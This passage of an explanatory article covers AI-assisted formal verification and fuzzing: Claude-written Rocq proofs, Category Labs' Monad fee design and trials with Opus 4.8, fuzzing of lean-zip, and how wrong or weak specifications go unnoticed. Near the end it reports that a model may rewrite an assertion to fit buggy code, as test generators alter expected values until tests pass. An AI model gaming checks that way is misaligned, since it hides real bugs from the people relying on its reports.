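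For the bank's first harness, the rule would be that `list_transactions` finishes normally for every string of bytes. A proof of this would fail at the division, because nothing rules out a page size of 0. Once the programmer rejects sizes below 1, the proof could succeed even with the wrong offset still in place, because skipping ten transactions doesn't cause a crash. If the harness also asserted that the joined pages equal the full list, the proof would fail until somebody corrected the offset.

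The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a typical one is about 600,000 lines long, according to the Ukrainian news report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (РБК-Україна). Rocq checks the proofs, which are too long for people to review, but people still have to review the specification.

РБК-Україна reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Another depends on the order in which a program uses its open files. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

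The guarantees apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, a compiler error can't invalidate them, but they don't cover the same library compiled for a different processor. They also leave out programs with several threads, so they wouldn't address bugs like the one in libhl that appears when another thread changes a list at the wrong moment.

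### Bugs that appear while someone writes the proof

Stating a rule precisely can expose a bug before anyone completes a proof. Category Labs develops software for Monad, a blockchain that accepts transactions before each account's latest balance is available. The system reserves part of every balance to enforce the rule that customers can pay the fee for any accepted transaction when it runs.

An early design checked only the balance of whoever sent a transaction. But Bob's transaction could trigger code that emptied Alice's account, leaving nothing to pay for her next transaction, which had already been accepted. The company's engineers found this flaw in 2025 while writing a proof by hand. In June 2026 they gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the flaw but found another real one.

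A later bug was in the C++ code instead of the design, and it crashed a node on a test network. The engineers tried several ways of getting Opus 4.8 to find it:

| What the model received and had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| The code and the design document, to review | Missed the bug and reported one that wasn't real |
| A formal specification of the function, to sketch a proof | Wrote a false proof |
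| The same specification, to find a counterexample | Found the bug |

The company now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only when none turn up. This takes less work than starting with a proof, since an agent may otherwise spend days trying to prove something false. The approach is consistent with the Anthropic experiment that Help Net Security described, in which review found far more bugs once the model was given the rule that the code broke.

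The engineers already knew about these bugs when they ran the trials, and they say there were too few to settle anything. Models are also getting better at finding such bugs without attempting a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 needed a proof attempt to find another design bug that Opus 4.8 found in an ordinary review.

### What fuzzing found around a proved program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under 1 GB:

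$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults outside it.

The first bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. When a 156-byte archive lists the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

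The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into a block of 23 bytes. A proof about lean-zip assumes the runtime works, so it could not reveal this bug.

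The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean's type system already prevents most of the memory errors that the fuzzers were looking for, so an unverified Lean program might have done just as well. To test the theorem itself, a harness would have to compress data, decompress it and compare the output with the original.

### When the rule is wrong

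All of these methods depend on having the right rules. The table shows how a model could get them wrong for `list_transactions`.

| Proposed rule | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every page has exactly `size` transactions | Too strict, since the last page may be shorter | False alarm on correct code |
| Page *p* starts after the first *p* × `size` transactions | Copied from the faulty line | No violation, and a proof would succeed |
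| No transaction appears on two pages | True, but too weak | No violation, although ten transactions are missing |
| Nothing about who owns the account | Missing | Nobody checks |

People at least notice a rule that is too strict. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built assumed that a class called `LookupDict` in the requests library behaves like an ordinary dictionary, because of its name and because it builds on Python's dictionary class. Its maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it isn't meant to. The agent also proposed that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday. The function doesn't always do so for the older Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, though they admitted it was confusing.

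To avoid such mistakes, the agent's instructions require every rule to have support from the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function. This reduces guesswork, but it can't expose a wrong rule if the documentation describes a bug as correct behavior. It also discourages the agent from proposing unwritten rules, such as one about who may read an account.

Code-Augur tests its rules by trying to violate them, which works well when the model has misunderstood the program. In gpsd, the limit of 184 satellites was wrong because one type of receiver can legitimately report 230, so the developers enlarged the program's table to match. The same rule had earlier exposed an incomplete repair. The developers' first fix for a crash protected only one of more than ten functions that read the table, and the rule still failed because the bad number was still getting in.

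The weak step is the model's decision whether a violation is a bug in the code or a mistake in the rule. Suppose the model asserts that page 1 starts with the oldest transaction, and the fuzzer immediately finds a violation. If the model then reads `offset = page * size` and concludes that pages start at 0, it will change the assertion to match the bug, just as test generators change a correct expected value until the test passes. Luo and colleagues don't report how often this happens. An assertion may also survive only because the fuzzer never reached it.

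Anthropic and Theorem avoid much of the guessing by starting from existing harnesses, but if a harness checks only for crashes, the resulting proof covers only crashes. Category Labs has people judge the specification, but they still overlooked some rules. After proving that accepted transactions can pay their fees, they found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which no rule forbade. Their proof of the design also relies on seven assumptions about how transactions run that they haven't yet proved.

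A rule that is too weak is hard to notice because it never fails. One remedy, borrowed from mutation testing, is to break the program on purpose and see whether the rule fails. If `list_transactions` returned an empty list for every page, the rule that no transaction appears twice would still hold, showing the bank that it needs a stronger one. The rule about joined pages would fail as soon as the tool tried an account with a transaction in it.
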